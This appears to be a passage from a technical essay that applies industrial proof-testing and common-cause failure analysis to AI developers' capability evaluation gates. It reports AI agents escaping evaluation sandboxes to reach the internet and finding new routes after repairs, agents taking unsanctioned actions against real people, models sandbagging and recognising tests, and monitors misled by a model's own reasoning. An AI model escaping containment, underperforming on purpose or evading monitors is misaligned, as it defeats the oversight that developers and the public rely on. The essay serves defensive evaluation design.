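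The last check is hard because evaluators need very difficult tasks to measure the strongest models, and they can't always tell a difficult task from an impossible one. A developer that keeps unsolved tasks in the set should at least let the model report that it is stuck and end the run without penalty.

An untested model trips the main gate by default, so skipping the test doesn't get it through. If a monitor cuts a run short, the test is invalid and the resulting low score doesn't count as a pass. An actual escape is strong evidence of hacking ability and should trip the main gate, whatever the official score.

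After an escape, the developer should repeat the whole preliminary gate before restarting. OpenAI resumed testing two days after shutting down the compromised service, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again. A search for other routes might not have found the one they used, but live monitoring could have caught them using it.

### Measuring ability with some protection left on

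A developer can keep some protection in place without making the test less accurate. Safeguards that make a model refuse hacking tasks have to be off, or the test measures the refusals. But a monitor that guards the edge of the sandbox can stay on, because it doesn't interfere with what the model does to its assigned target. Like the operator beside the tank, the monitor replaces the protection that the test has removed.

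Some tests are less realistic without a connection to the outside world. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems, ended the tests and declared an incident.

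A developer can replace some of that access with stored copies of web pages. If this lowers the score, the loss belongs in the allowance for weak elicitation. Where a test needs the live internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go outside the agreed limits. The preliminary gate should require them to show, before the test starts, that they can.

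### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI has adopted much of this approach. Code written by a model must run in a stronger sandbox, and for riskier work, a single break-in should no longer be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI requires its strictest security for Astra and all cyber-related work. It also requires monitoring of every evaluation and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

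The security rule is more robust than the monitoring rule because it depends partly on the kind of work, which OpenAI knows in advance. The monitoring rule depends on the model's capability, which OpenAI has to forecast because the model may not have been tested yet.

OpenAI's technical report also says the company is building a way to end evaluations automatically if alerted staff do not respond within a short period, so its 30-minute rule would no longer depend only on people.

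### Would the production safeguards have prevented the break-in?

On 1 September, OpenAI said its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, "based on retrospective testing". Its classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. With the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

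The claim is plausible, but it doesn't mean OpenAI could have run the same test safely with every safeguard turned on, because the classifiers would have prevented the break-in by blocking the hacking tasks themselves. The automatic reviewer's result is more useful because a similar reviewer could guard the edge of the sandbox.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But during its investigation, the company improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the monitors should do well on this incident and may do worse on the next. Replaying old transcripts also can't show how agents would have responded to being blocked, and in July they responded to the repairs by finding another way out.

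In Anthropic's retrospective tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But one set of monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model's written reasoning led those monitors to wrongly classify the environment as simulated. Developers should therefore also give monitors evidence that the model didn't write, such as network records.

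Newer models have done better in simulated versions of these incidents, but not well enough to relax containment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of OpenAI's tests, while Astra never did. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well these rates predict behaviour on the real internet.

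Even a reliable alert helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's security tool raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. No rule required them to stop the run, even though they had the information they needed to do so.

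## Proof-testing the gate with models of known ability

OpenAI's alarm worked on 27 June, but nobody had to act on it. Testing only the alarm would not have revealed this, so a developer has to test the whole gate, from the first evaluation to the hold that follows. The developer also has to repeat the test, because a gate that worked last year may no longer work.

### How faults build up between tests

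An evaluation suite, like the petrol tank's float switch, can develop hidden faults that remain until somebody finds them, so the chance that it is broken grows with the time since its last test. For example, a software update may break a grader, or outsiders may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities than the testers use. A proof test followed by a repair removes the accumulated risk, but only from faults that the test can reveal.

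*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), lists several reasons why tests miss some faults. Testing certain parts would destroy them, and testing others would expose workers to toxic or flammable material. A biological evaluation has a similar limit, because nobody can check it by letting a novice make a real weapon.

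In engineering, proof test coverage, C, is the share of hidden dangerous faults that a test can reveal. Suppose such faults arise at a rate of λ per year, and the developer runs the test every T years and overhauls the whole system every L years.

The faults that the test can reveal arise at a rate of Cλ, so by the same averaging as for the float switch they contribute ½CλT. The other faults arise at a rate of (1 − C)λ and stay until the overhaul, so their average is ½(1 − C)λL. Adding the two gives the average probability of failure on demand:

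PFDavg = ½·C·λ·T + ½·(1 − C)·λ·L

Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives the same formula for plants. With perfect coverage (C = 1), the formula reduces to λT/2, as it did for the petrol tank.

The hypothetical developer's evaluation suite is one channel of its gate, meaning one way the gate can detect a capability. The suite develops a hidden dangerous fault about once every five years (λ = 0.2), and the developer rebuilds it every three years (L = 3). A yearly test that found every fault would give a PFD of 0.1. The table shows the PFD when the test misses some faults.

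| Testing (all figures invented) | From faults the test can reveal | From faults it can't reveal | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 60% coverage | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.18 |
| Quarterly, 60% coverage | 0.015 | 0.120 | 0.135 |
| Yearly, 90% coverage | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.12 |
| Quarterly, 90% coverage | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.05 |

If the developer tests yearly at 60 per cent coverage, testing four times as often would cut the PFD by a quarter. Raising coverage to 90 per cent would cut it by a third without any more tests. Even a daily test at 60 per cent coverage could not bring the PFD below 0.12, because the faults it can't reveal would remain. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, likewise advises plant engineers that a strong test done less often is better than a weak test done often. Frequency matters more once coverage is high. At 90 per cent, moving from yearly to quarterly tests more than halves the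 PFD.

The formula slightly overstates the PFD when faults are this common. For yearly tests at 60 per cent, an exact calculation gives about 0.16 instead of 0.18. The assumption about the overhaul is more doubtful. A plant can replace an old valve with a new one, but a rebuilt evaluation suite may contain new mistakes from its first day.

### Putting a seeded model through the gate

A developer proof-tests a gate by running the whole process, including the decision meeting, on a model it knows has the dangerous capability, without telling the evaluators. This model is "seeded", meaning planted among the real candidates.

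A coordinator outside the evaluation team chooses the model and gives it the name and paperwork of a new release. The evaluators test it and write their report as usual, and the decision makers decide what to do. The coordinator then checks that their decision takes effect, for example by trying to deploy the model after they have ordered a hold, and only afterwards tells everyone which model it was. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. The seeded model is dangerous, so it needs the same containment as any other model under test.

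The test should include the meeting because people can explain away a correct score, for example by deciding that the threshold is too cautious. If the coordinator stops the test when the evaluators submit their report, the test won't reveal this kind of fault.

The coordinator should also plant some harmless models. Otherwise a gate that trips on everything would pass the test.

The seeded model's capability also matters. The invented developer's gate trips at a score of 185, and the limit is 200. A seeded model with a true score of 230 would trip the gate even if the suite scored it 40 points too low. A model at exactly 200 would get through if the suite scored it more than 15 points too low, so it tests whether the 15-point safety margin is still adequate.

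A good seeded model can be hard to find. An old model that turned out to be above the threshold already exists, but evaluators may recognise it from its style or scores. If no model has reached the threshold, the developer could teach a model a harmless skill of similar difficulty and have the gate treat that skill as dangerous. This would test the graders, the elicitation and the meeting, but not whether the real tasks measure the real danger.

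To estimate coverage, plant engineers list the ways a part can fail and mark the ones their test would reveal. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) does this for a shut-off valve. Closing the valve, timing how long it takes and inspecting it reveals every listed type of failure except internal leakage, which accounts for 15 per cent of failures, so the coverage is 85 per cent. In the association's worked example, a pressure protection system cuts risk by a factor of 717 if tests are perfect. With realistic coverage for each part, the factor falls to 295.

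The invented developer can do the same for its suite.

| Hidden fault | Share of faults (invented) | Model that shows its ability openly | Model that also refuses and underperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks or grader | 25% | Revealed | Revealed |
| Weak elicitation | 25% | Revealed | Revealed |
| Wrong model or settings | 10% | Revealed | Revealed |
| Refusals marked as wrong answers | 15% | Missed | Revealed |
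| Failure to see through sandbagging | 15% | Missed | Revealed |
| Missing threat model | 10% | Missed | Missed |
| Coverage | | 60% | 90% |

The harder seeded model raises coverage from 60 to 90 per cent because it tests parts of the suite that an open, cooperative model does not. The 90 per cent figure is probably too high, since evaluators who detect one kind of sandbagging may miss another. Seeded models also cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought of.

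### How often auditors find what others have planted

Anthropic has come closest to a proof test of a real pre-release process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher who has a similar role in the company's real alignment audits ran a lighter version of the audit with help from an automated auditor. He classified all five models correctly within two hours.

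The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of them into averages and a summary. This is worrying for a gate, because decision makers are more likely to read the summary than the transcripts.

It was still an easier test than a gate would face. The saboteurs did not try to hide, and the auditor knew he was playing a game. He looked for bad conduct rather than dangerous ability, and the audit ended with his verdict instead of a decision meeting.

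Auditors did much worse when models concealed an ability. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, run by Taylor and colleagues, the blue team was confident after the first round that only one of the five models should be deployed, but that model was sandbagging. A developer that followed this advice would have held back all three honest models and released a dangerous one.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. They then ran an automated investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The investigator could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. An earlier Anthropic agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

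In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried a statistical check that needs no investigator. The check looks for improbable patterns of answers, such as a model failing easy questions and passing hard ones. The researchers told models to be excessively cautious on all or only some of the questions in a safety test, and set the check to flag one normal model in ten.

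| Test | What was hidden | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, person and automated auditor | Open sabotage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first round | Ability | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training allowed | Ability | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat tools | Behaviour | 35.5% of runs | No harmless models included |
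| Sheshadri and colleagues, best extra tool | Behaviour | 58.0% of runs | No harmless models included |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, some questions | Normal behaviour | At least 80% | 10% |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, all questions | Normal behaviour | About 20% in two of three versions | 10% |

People can also plant flaws in the research itself. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors carried out 104 blind audits of research records. They did barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.59) and fully identified 17 per cent of the planted flaws.

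Each of these rates depends on how the researchers made the planted models, so none of them measures a real gate's coverage. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

Experiments on recovering hidden ability show the same dependence. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on small models whose makers had suppressed an ability. When the ability was locked behind a password, showing one of the models five worked examples brought its accuracy to 58 per cent, while retraining the whole model brought it to 28 per cent. When the makers had suppressed the ability by disrupting the model's internal activity, the examples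 brought accuracy to 27 per cent and retraining brought it to 58 per cent. An evaluation team that had proof-tested its methods on only one of these models would have chosen the wrong method for the other.

Retraining had looked more dependable in the auditing game. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, failed in a 2025 benchmark, but *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a form of it worked as well as retraining on eleven locked models.

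A developer should therefore plant several kinds of model, made by people who don't run the evaluations, and report a detection rate for each kind. Although a single miss reveals a fault, a few detections can't establish a low PFD.

### The switch at Buncefield

A proof test can also leave a safety system broken. This happened at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, where a petrol tank overflowed on 11 December 2005. The official report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes a tank with a gauge and a separate high-level switch, much like the tank in this reference. At 3.05 in the morning, the gauge stuck while petrol was still arriving. The switch should then have shut the valves, but it didn't work.

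Technicians tested the switch by raising a small lever. Afterwards they were supposed to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there, because the switch could not work if the lever dropped any lower. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they never fitted it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the position that disabled the switch, or fall into it, and the report says the switch was "left effectively inoperable after the test".

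Petrol began to spill at 5.37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after six. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

The PFD formula assumes that every test leaves the system working. Suppose instead that one test in twenty leaves the invented developer's gate disabled until the next test. This adds about 0.05 to the PFD, which roughly doubles the best figure in the earlier table. Testing more often doesn't reduce this added amount, because each test is another chance to leave the gate disabled.

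A coordinator could leave a gate disabled by switching off an automatic alert, changing the register of model versions or substituting a stored result to disguise a seeded model, and then forgetting to undo the change. Someone who did not run the test should check every setting afterwards and confirm that a simple failing score still triggers a hold. The switch's manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from falling below the horizontal. A developer can add a similar safeguard by making every temporary setting expire automatically.

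The depot also had a red emergency stop button on its control screen, which several supervisors believed would close the tank valves. Nobody had connected it, and the contractor never tested it. The depot's auditors had checked whether safety arrangements existed, but not whether they worked. An AI developer's order to withdraw a model could fail in the same way if nobody has ever carried one out.

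### When dangerous models arrive more often than tests

Proof tests are useful only if they usually find a fault before the system is needed. IEC 61511 calls a safety function low-demand if the plant needs it no more than once a year, and high-demand otherwise. Chemical Processing's *Safety Instrumented Systems* adds a rule of thumb that engineers should treat the function as high-demand and stop relying on proof tests once demands come more than twice as often as the tests.

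Suppose the invented developer's two dangerous models a year arrive at random times. Yearly tests would find only about 43 per cent of detectable faults before the next dangerous model arrives, while quarterly tests would find about 79 per cent. Yearly tests with 60 per cent coverage would therefore catch about a quarter of all new faults in time, and quarterly tests with 90 per cent coverage would catch about 70 per cent.

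The gate of a developer with several major releases a year can be in low-demand or high-demand mode, depending on how often those releases place a real demand on it. The invented developer releases six models a year and its gate faces two demands, which puts it in high-demand mode. Another developer might also release six models a year but have safeguards ready for nearly all of them, so its gate would face a real demand only once every two years and be in low-demand mode.

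With yearly tests at 60 per cent coverage, the low-demand formula gives the invented developer 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 misses a year, although its suite develops only 0.2 hidden faults a year. In a plant, an overflow exposes the jammed float and somebody repairs it, so there can't be more accidents than faults. But a gate may miss a dangerous model without anyone noticing, and the same fault can then let the next one through. So 0.36 is the better estimate if misses stay hidden, and 0.2 is an upper limit if each miss is discovered before the next dangerous model arrives.

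A developer rarely knows its demand rate in advance, because it relies on the same gate to learn which models are dangerous. Unless it has safeguards ready for the next threshold, it should plan for high demand.

A developer knows when each model will reach the gate, whereas a plant operator doesn't know when a tank will overfill. The developer can therefore send a seeded model through alongside each real one, in random order. If the gate misses the seeded model, the real model's pass is invalid and the gate trips. Faults that the test can reveal then have almost no time to cause harm. The invented developer's PFD would fall to the second half of the formula, which is 0.12 at 60 per cent coverage and 0.03 at 90 per cent.

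This would roughly double the evaluation work, which is feasible for automated hacking tests but hardly for laboratory studies that take months. For those, the developer would have to either test less often and accept a higher PFD, or prepare the safeguards in advance.

### Learning from real demands

Real demands on a safety system can reveal problems that planned tests miss. Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, describes a refinery heater with an automatic shutdown for low gas pressure. Its designers expected the plant to need the shutdown about once in 30 years. Budget cuts then reduced gas filter maintenance from quarterly to yearly, the filter clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years. Staff had carried out every proof test on schedule. At the real demand rate, the shutdown needed to meet SIL 3 instead of SIL 1.

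IEC 61511 now requires plants to track how often each safety function faces a demand, what caused the demand and what happened next. A capability gate's log should include every trip that later tests confirm and every dangerous ability found only after release. Outsiders often find these abilities, as researchers did when they gave GPT-4 Turbo better hacking tools.

After such a discovery, the developer should rerun its original evaluation on the exact version it released. If the score is still low, the evaluation suite is faulty and may have underestimated other models too. If the score is now high, the original run probably went wrong, perhaps because of incorrect settings. The developer should then retest the model with the outsiders' methods. If the model scores above the threshold and was released without the required safeguards, the discovery counts as a miss. If the model scores below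 the threshold, the difference between the scores still shows whether the allowance for weak elicitation was large enough.

Staff should save the evidence before they repair anything. Chemical Processing advises technicians to record the "as found" condition of equipment before taking it apart. For an evaluation, this means keeping the prompts, the grader, the settings and the transcripts. At Buncefield, the gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and didn't always log the fault. The operations manager never learned how often the gauge stuck, and nobody properly identified the cause.

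Suppose the invented developer expects two demands a year, but in one year it logs three confirmed trips and one dangerous ability that a customer found after release. Four or more demands would occur by chance in about one year in seven even if the true rate were still two, so this doesn't prove that the rate has doubled. If it has, the developer will miss twice as many models at the same PFD. The developer should act on the customer's discovery at once, because the fault that hid the ability may still be in the suite when it tests the next model.

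## Why several evaluations can fail together

A fault that makes one evaluation suite miss a dangerous ability may not affect a different kind of test. An AI developer can therefore add a second test to its gate, such as a red team of specialists who try to draw out the ability by hand. How much this helps depends on how the gate combines the results and how often both tests fail for the same reason.

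### Voting between channels

The engineer can wire the two switches one after the other, so that the current holding the valve open passes through both. The valve then closes if either switch opens. This one-out-of-two voting (1oo2) prevents an overflow when one float jams, but a break in either switch stops a delivery. If the engineer wires the switches side by side, the current can flow through either, so both have to open before the valve closes (2oo2). A single broken wire no longer causes a false trip, but a single jammed float lets the tank overflow. With three switches, the engineer can set the valve to close when any two open (2oo3), and the system tolerates one jammed float or one broken wire.

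Suppose each of the invented developer's two channels misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and trips falsely on 10 per cent of harmless ones. This miss rate is slightly higher than that of the developer's suite with yearly proof tests at 60 per cent coverage. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both miss a given dangerous model is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability that at least one trips falsely on a given harmless model is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

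| Voting rule (all figures invented) | Miss rate | False-trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Either of two trips the gate | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Both of two must agree | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Any of three trips the gate | 0.008 | 0.27 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.10 | 0.03 |

If the main aim is to prevent misses, any one channel should be able to trip the gate, though this causes more false trips. The two-of-three rule keeps false trips rare but misses more than twice as many dangerous models as the either-of-two rule.

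Under the three main frameworks, people weigh the evidence together instead of counting votes. This process can change from 1oo2 to 2oo2 without anyone deciding that it should. If the red team reports a dangerous ability and the decision makers dismiss the report because the benchmark scores are low, the gate in effect trips only when both channels report danger. The miss rate is then 0.36, which is higher than with one channel. A developer can guard against this by writing down the voting rule before any results arrive.

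### The beta factor

The 0.04 is right only if a miss by one channel doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Two float switches may come from the same faulty batch, or the same technician may set both wrongly. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause, such as the technician's mistake, from the coupling factor, which exposes both switches to that cause. Their examples of coupling factors include shared software, staff, procedures and location.

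The usual way to account for such failures is the beta factor, β, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is the share of a channel's failures that strike the other channels too. If each channel misses a fraction p of dangerous models, βp of those misses are shared and (1 − β)p are the channel's own. For two channels, either of which can trip the gate,

miss rate ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With p = 0.2 and β = 0.3, this gives 0.06 + 0.14² ≈ 0.08, twice the figure for independent channels. At two demands a year, the invented developer would miss a dangerous model about once every six years instead of once every twelve or thirteen. A third channel lowers the miss rate only to 0.06 + 0.14³ ≈ 0.06. Further channels can't bring it below 0.06, because the shared failures affect every channel.

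The formula is simplified. It treats the channels as equally good and gives each a fixed chance of missing any dangerous model. The plant version, which Rausand and Lundteigen give for two channels tested at the same time, is

PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λT]² / 3 + βλT / 2.

The first term has a denominator of 3, whereas squaring the average for one channel would give a denominator of 4. The difference arises because both switches are most likely to have failed just before the next test, even when their faults are independent. If all of the invented developer's misses came from faults that build up between tests, the plant formula would give 0.086 instead of 0.080.

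Both versions also assume that a shared cause disables every channel. Some causes disable only two of three channels, so the simple model can understate the benefit of a third channel when any one channel can trip the gate.

When the individual channels are reliable, shared failures can account for most of the combined probability of failure even if β is small. The 61508 Association's worked example of a pressure protection system uses three pressure sensors with two-of-three voting and a β of 10 per cent. By the association's figures, shared failures account for about 93 per cent of the sensors' combined probability of failure on demand.

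### Where the values come from

Engineers get β from expert judgement, checklists or records of real failures. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 scores a system on eight factors and gives a β of at most 30 per cent. It weights procedures most heavily, ahead of physical separation. IEC 61508-6, the part of the standard that covers such calculations, has a checklist of about 40 questions that gives a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for logic, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and final elements.

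Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations with the staff who ran them. The values they reported for common cause failures were higher than those in an earlier Norwegian handbook and above the top of the IEC range (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*).

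| Equipment | IEC 61508-6 checklist | Earlier handbook | SINTEF field data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.5–5% | Not compared | Not estimated |
| Process transmitters (level, pressure, temperature, flow) | 1–10% | 6% | 15% |
| Gas and fire detectors | 1–10% | 7% | 15% |
| Shutdown and blowdown valves | 1–10% | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 1–10% | 5% | 20% |

These values are rough. Among the level transmitters, the researchers found 54 hidden dangerous failures, of which 13 came from three shared events that affected nine, two and two instruments. Counting all 13 gives a β of 24 per cent, treating each event as a pair gives 13 per cent, and a third method gives 18 per cent. The installations also differed widely, with some having no shared failures in certain equipment groups and others having a great many.

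The 0.3 in the invented example is a guess. It equals Humphreys' maximum and exceeds every SINTEF value, on the assumption that two evaluations of one model usually have more in common than two valves. The developer could estimate β from its own proof tests by counting how often both channels miss the same seeded model, but this would take a long time. Among 50 dangerous seeded models, the developer should expect two joint misses if the channels are independent and four if β is 0.3, and chance could easily produce that difference.

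### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. A computer would run all the versions and take the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in a 1986 paper.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately but used the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

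Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. The students' different backgrounds didn't prevent this, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities.

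Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students blamed the result on a "casual programming process", classroom programmers and inadequate testing, and said their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics' published experiments had not tested for independence. The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did run the statistical test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

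Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, but their result is sometimes overstated. Voting still helped a great deal in their experiment. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about one. A developer can therefore expect a second channel to help, but by much less than multiplying the miss rates suggests.

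### Language models repeat the result

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They used the original specification and varied the agent software, the model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 for one program to 131 for three.

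In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve models and 224 programming problems to measure how much of the benefit of voting is lost when programs fail together. Voting among three or five programs gave 43 or 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the programs, the figure fell below 30 per cent. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

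Gates often use language models to grade answers, so correlated grading errors affect them directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time.

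Kohli expresses this as an effective number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With nine judges and ρ = 0.39, the result is about 2.2. More judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

Stronger models still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Across all the leading models tested, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's models.

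We can compare these correlations with the invented example. If two channels each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss with a probability of

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8.

A correlation of 0.25 gives 0.08, the same as a β of 0.3. A correlation of 0.56 gives 0.13, the same as a β of about 0.6. This shows that 0.3 is not an absurdly pessimistic guess when the channels rely on similar models. It doesn't show that a real gate has a β of 0.6, because judging answers is a different task from detecting a dangerous ability.

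The correlation was lowest between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, at 0.07, but the smaller models were much less accurate. On one of the two datasets, adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90 to 91.5 per cent. The three models from different companies did better by themselves, at 93.3 per cent.

Majority voting can also discard a correct minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. A gate that trips when any one channel gives a warning can act on a lone correct warning, even if nobody knows in advance which channel to trust, but it will also trip on a lone false warning.

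### What the channels of an evaluation suite share

The most serious shared cause of failure is the model under test. If it can recognise a test and deliberately underperforms, it may do so with the benchmark suite, the red team and an outside evaluator. OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that monitors might not catch this. A single refusal habit can also lower scores on many biology tests, without any intent to deceive.

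The model may also have helped to build its own tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, highlights Anthropic's admission that, under time pressure, it used the model to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence that infrastructure. This is not evidence that Opus 4.6 did so, but even an unintentional error in shared infrastructure could affect every test that runs on it.

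An elicitation team brings the same habits to every test, so if its members don't know a good prompting technique, all their tests will lack it. The evidence for this in AI is indirect. In a review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which shows that such gaps can affect more than one test. Engineers already treat shared staff and procedures as coupling factors in industrial plants.

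Different teams can still share a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. For example, when Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Any evaluators who used Claude Code without checking that log would have attributed the older model's answers to Fable 5, however different their test questions were.

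When several evaluations share a grader model, the grader's errors can make them all underestimate a model's capability, which is the dangerous direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' real accuracy with the accuracy a judge model would assign them. When a model was more accurate than its judge, the judge underrated it, because the judge marked correct answers as wrong on questions that it got wrong itself. A new frontier model is likely to be more capable than an older grader, so every test that uses that grader may score it too low. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* raises a related concern, that the model's evaluators came largely from its own family and might agree because they shared assumptions.

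Common training data may explain part of this agreement. On one public leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9 per cent of their joint errors. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models in general. These results don't prove that training data is the cause. Leaked test questions are a clearer case, since one leak can raise scores on several benchmarks.

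Limited outside access can make independent evaluators fail together too. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results. Some of those results depended on internal testing software, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable in the public interface. If three outside groups all test the public version with its safeguards on, their low scores may all reflect the same restriction.

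### Ranking the defences

Adding another benchmark to the suite removes almost none of these causes. The table lists four better defences. Each removes some of the causes, and the table ranks them by how much of the gate those causes can affect.

| Rank | Defence | Shared causes it removes or reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation | Test recognition, underperformance and refusals | Mistakes by the team and its tools |
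| 2 | Outside evaluators with deep access | One elicitation team, harness and grader; limited outside access | A model that hides its ability from everyone |
| 3 | Separate teams and tools within the company | One elicitation team, harness and grader; the model's role in its own tests | The company's assumptions and pressures, and the model itself |
| 4 | Different types of evidence | Leaked questions, broken tasks and the faults of one test format | Anything shared by the people, tools or model |

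The first defence ranks highest because a model that hides its ability can defeat every other channel. Developers can apply this defence by retraining the model on correct answers, which restored hidden performance in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. They can also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to include evaluations that used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. Developers can also forecast a new model's ability from its training compute and its predecessors' scores, and investigate if the measured score is much lower than forecast.

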